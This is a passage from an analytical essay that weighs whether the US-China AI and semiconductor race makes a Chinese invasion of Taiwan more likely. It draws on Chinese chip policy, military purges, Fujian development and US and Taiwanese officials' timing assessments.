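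Xi has meanwhile disrupted his high command. His anti-corruption campaign has left the Central Military Commission, the seven-seat body that runs the armed forces, with only two active members, including him. Erickson (2026), in *Latest Pentagon Report*, stresses that the military kept advancing towards its 2027 goal despite the purges. But the American officials who spoke to Reuters thought the military had achieved less in 2025 than it intended. A leader who believed he had to fight within a year or two would have had a strong reason to postpone such a purge, unless he thought the commanders he removed would lose the war.

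### Signs that Beijing expects to have time

Several Chinese policies make more sense if the government expects years of peace. Regulators have discouraged purchases of Nvidia chips since 2025, when they told large technology companies to stop buying a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. This leaves Chinese AI companies with less computing power now in order to build a stronger domestic industry later, which is a bad choice if the next two years will decide the AI contest.

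According to Hsiao, Chinese regulators are weighing a proposal to go further and stop companies such as Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance from using foreign foundries, including TSMC, to make their advanced chips. China would then voluntarily give up some of the foundry access that American rules still allow. Hsiao argues that cutting Chinese AI companies' ties to Taiwanese suppliers would make little sense if the aim were to seize TSMC's plants.

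The proposal could also be meant to prepare for a war. Companies that no longer depend on Taiwan would suffer less if a war stopped its plants, so denial would hurt China less. But moving designs to a new foundry takes years, and SMIC does not have enough good capacity to replace TSMC, so the proposal could only be preparation for a distant war.

Construction along the Chinese coast suggests that Beijing does not expect war soon, according to Liu (2026), *The Taiwan Strait is not on the verge of war*. Ningrong Liu, who grew up in Fujian, the province facing Taiwan, describes new railways, industrial parks and an airport three kilometres from Kinmen, the island that Mao's artillery shelled in the 1950s. Beijing also subsidises Fujian companies to hire young Taiwanese. Liu thinks a government expecting war soon would instead spend its money on mobilisation and on protecting the coast.

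Liu accepts that the construction does not rule out a war. Railways and airports can serve an army as well as tourists, and local officials build them to meet growth targets without knowing what Xi intends. The hiring subsidies are better evidence of patience, because drawing young Taiwanese into the mainland economy would take years to have any political effect.

### Whose stakes the AI race has raised

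Hsiao mainly argues that the AI race has changed Taiwan's importance less for Beijing than for Washington. Chinese leaders saw unification as essential to what they call national rejuvenation long before large language models existed. Xi has tied it to his legacy and would want it even if Taiwan had no chip industry.

American dependence on Taiwan, by contrast, is growing with each generation of AI hardware. Nvidia's Vera Rubin system relies on 150 Taiwanese suppliers. AMD's competing system depends on Taiwanese packaging and assembly firms, and OpenAI turned to TSMC to make its first chip. Hsiao doubts that new American plants will make a meaningful difference before the AI competition reaches a decisive stage.

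This is a strong argument against the idea that Beijing wants Taiwan for its factories. It is a weaker argument against denial, because a Chinese leader could read the same evidence as a reason to stop the island's exports. The greater American stake would raise the risk of intervention, which might outweigh that temptation. But if Beijing had always assumed that the United States would fight, the greater stake would add little deterrence, and denial would be more attractive.

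Hsiao would like Washington to use this dependence to persuade Beijing that stability in the strait serves both countries. That would be easier if China still relied on TSMC too, but export controls and Beijing's own plans are reducing that reliance.

### When officials expect a war

American officials have become less worried about 2027. In March 2026 the US intelligence agencies assessed that China did not plan to invade that year and had no fixed timeline for unification. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Intelligence* (2026) notes that this contradicted a common interpretation of Burns's statement, that 2027 was a planned date for war. China's foreign ministry spokesman replied that Taiwan was an internal Chinese affair, according to AFP's *China not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027, US intel report* (2026).

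In an October Reuters report, two current American officials, a former one and another person familiar with the matter said that an invasion before 2028 looked increasingly unlikely (The Straits Times, *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan as unlikely before 2028*, 2026). Their main reasons were that the purges had delayed military readiness and that Beijing wanted to see the result of Taiwan's 2028 election, which some Chinese officials hope will produce a friendlier government.

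The same people thought the danger would rise if the DPP won a fourth consecutive term, especially under Lai. One said that 2028 would then become "pretty sporty". They disagreed about whether the American election that year would matter much to Beijing. One official also said that China had concluded from the wars in Ukraine and Iran that an invasion must succeed quickly, and that much of what this would require was not yet in place.

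| Date | Who | View of timing | Reasons reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | Admiral Davidson | A threat within six years | China's military build-up |
| March 2026 | US intelligence agencies | No plan to invade in 2027 | An invasion would be very difficult and might fail |
| October 2026 | US officials, to Reuters | Invasion unlikely before 2028 | Purges, readiness and Taiwan's election |
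| December 2026 | Taiwan's deputy foreign minister, Chen Ming-chi | "Something major" possible after the 2028 elections, perhaps later | Taiwan's elections |
| December 2026 | Admiral Paparo | No date, but Chinese confidence is growing | Larger forces and exercises |

Newsroom America's *Breaking Defense Previews Reagan Forum as Taiwan Warns on China* (2026) summarised the Breaking Defense interview in which Chen Ming-chi gave his warning. None of the reasons reported for these views mention chips. The US intelligence assessment discusses semiconductors as something a war would disrupt, but does not present them as a possible cause of one.

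These are American and Taiwanese judgements about Chinese motives, so they could be wrong. American officials also have a reason not to mention export controls, because that would imply US policy was making war more likely. But they readily discuss other American influences on Beijing, such as the US election, and they spoke to Reuters anonymously. If they had seen intelligence that chips were affecting Chinese planning, one of them might have mentioned it.

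*China's Closing Window* (2025), an essay from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, argues that Beijing's ambitions are running into structural limits, which narrow its options and shorten its timelines. It warns that Beijing may gamble on a crisis or a war to preserve the government's legitimacy. The essay distinguishes the pressure China puts on itself from the pressure other countries add, which includes chip controls. It argues that outside pressure, combined with deterrence and diplomatic ways out, could help restrain China.

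Diplomacy in 2026 gave Beijing some of what it had once tried to get by force. Since his trip in May, Trump has held off on approving a $14 billion arms package for Taiwan, which he called a "negotiating chip". Growing American military support for Taiwan was one of the main reasons China began shelling in 1954 and 1958. If Fravel is right, Trump's delay removes one of the causes of a crisis, even while his government tightens chip export controls. That cause could quickly return if Trump or his successor approved the package.

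So many possible triggers fall in or around 2028 that China's motives could be hard to tell apart. If China attacked after another DPP victory, the election would be enough to explain it, and a fear of falling behind in AI would be hard to detect. An attack before Taiwan votes would be stronger evidence of that fear, because Beijing would be giving up the chance that voters would choose a friendlier government. So would an attack after a victory for the Kuomintang, the opposition party that favours closer ties with the mainland.
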